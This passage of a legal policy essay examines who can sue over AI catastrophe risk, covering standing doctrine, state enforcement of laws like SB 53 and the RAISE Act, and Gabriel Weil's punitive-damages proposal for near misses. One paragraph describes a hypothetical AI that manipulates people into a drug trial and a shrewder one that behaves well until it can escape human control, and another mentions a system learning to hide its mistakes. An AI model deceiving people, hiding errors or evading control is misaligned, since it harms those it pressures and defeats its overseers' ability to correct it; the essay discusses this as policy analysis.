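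Other people then filed hundreds of such suits, often over markings that were merely out of date, and in 2011 Congress took away their right to sue for the penalty. An AI law with vague duties could attract similar plaintiffs. *Vermont Agency* also left open whether these suits unconstitutionally take too much power from the President, and in 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that those brought under the False Claims Act do. If higher courts agreed, Congress would lose its best way around the injury requirement.

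### Who enforces the AI safety laws

The legislatures that have regulated frontier AI mostly rely on public officials to enforce their laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risk. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for its penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Employees can sue if their company punishes them for reporting a danger, but that right doesn't let them stop the project. New York's RAISE Act likewise gives enforcement to the Attorney General and creates no private right to sue. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, seems to follow the same approach.

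An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by letting the Attorney General sue over a violation that posed an imminent threat to public safety, even if nobody had been hurt. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

Private plaintiffs who meet the UCL's standing rule may still be able to use SB 53 in state court. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed a UCL suit based on a banking law that itself gave customers no right to sue. A nonprofit could similarly argue that ignoring a published safety plan violates SB 53 and is therefore unlawful under the UCL. The companies would answer that the legislature left enforcement of SB 53 to the Attorney General, though the restriction applies to who may recover the law's penalties.

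Neither of two bills introduced in Congress in September 2025 seems to let a private person sue over an AI catastrophe before it occurs. The AI LEAD Act, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, would let people sue the makers of defective AI systems, but mainly for harm that has already happened. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would make developers submit advanced systems to government testing and fine those that refused.

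Public enforcement avoids the standing problem, as in Florida's suit. But officials may do nothing, and other people usually can't make them act. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that even states had no standing to demand that the federal government arrest more people under immigration law.

### Making a near miss expensive

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil suggests adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that could have been catastrophic. The developer would then also pay for the catastrophe it risked. Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that nobody could pay compensation afterwards, so ordinary damages give developers too little reason to be careful.

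Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug and tricks or pressures people into taking part. This reveals that the system is untrustworthy while the damage is still limited, and its users can shut it down. A shrewder system might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control.

Suppose that releasing a system creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $500 million. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss that does $10 million of damage. To make the developer face the full expected loss, a court would have to add this to the bill for the near miss:

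$500 million ÷ 0.01 = $50 billion

This fits federal standing rules much better than the nurse's claim does, because the people harmed in the drug trial have an ordinary past injury. They can sue without showing that a catastrophe is imminent. The 1,853 people whose alerts TransUnion had sent to businesses could seek punitive damages for the same reason. But no one would have standing to sue over a near miss that hurt nobody.

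The size of the punitive award is a bigger problem. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. Nine times $10 million is $90 million, less than 0.2% of what the formula requires. Courts might allow larger awards if a legislature wrote the formula into a statute, but they could still strike down an award 5,000 times the compensation. A court would also have to estimate the chance of the catastrophe, which has caused much trouble in standing cases, but here it would do so after an accident and with evidence from both sides.

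Weil concedes, in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that companies might also learn to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. He would therefore make the award depend heavily on how much preventing near misses also reduces the risk of catastrophe. If a precaution that halves the chance of a near miss also nearly halves the chance of a catastrophe, the award should be large. If the precaution only teaches the system to hide its mistakes, penalising the near miss does little good and might do harm.

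In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts two further limits. Some catastrophes may come without a smaller accident first. A company that pushes ahead may also lead its rivals to hurry and take less care, and making it pay for that would not be fair or practical. According to Harvard College (2026), where he spoke in February, he would combine punitive damages with strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer would then have a reason to ask about the danger before a model's release, although it could not pay for a catastrophe either.

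Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung give lawsuits a smaller role, mostly filling gaps until regulators take over. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. That is a good argument for making developers pay, but liability deters only a developer that expects to still exist when damages are due. For a danger that might arrive without warning and leave nobody to sue, the other three seem to have the better case.
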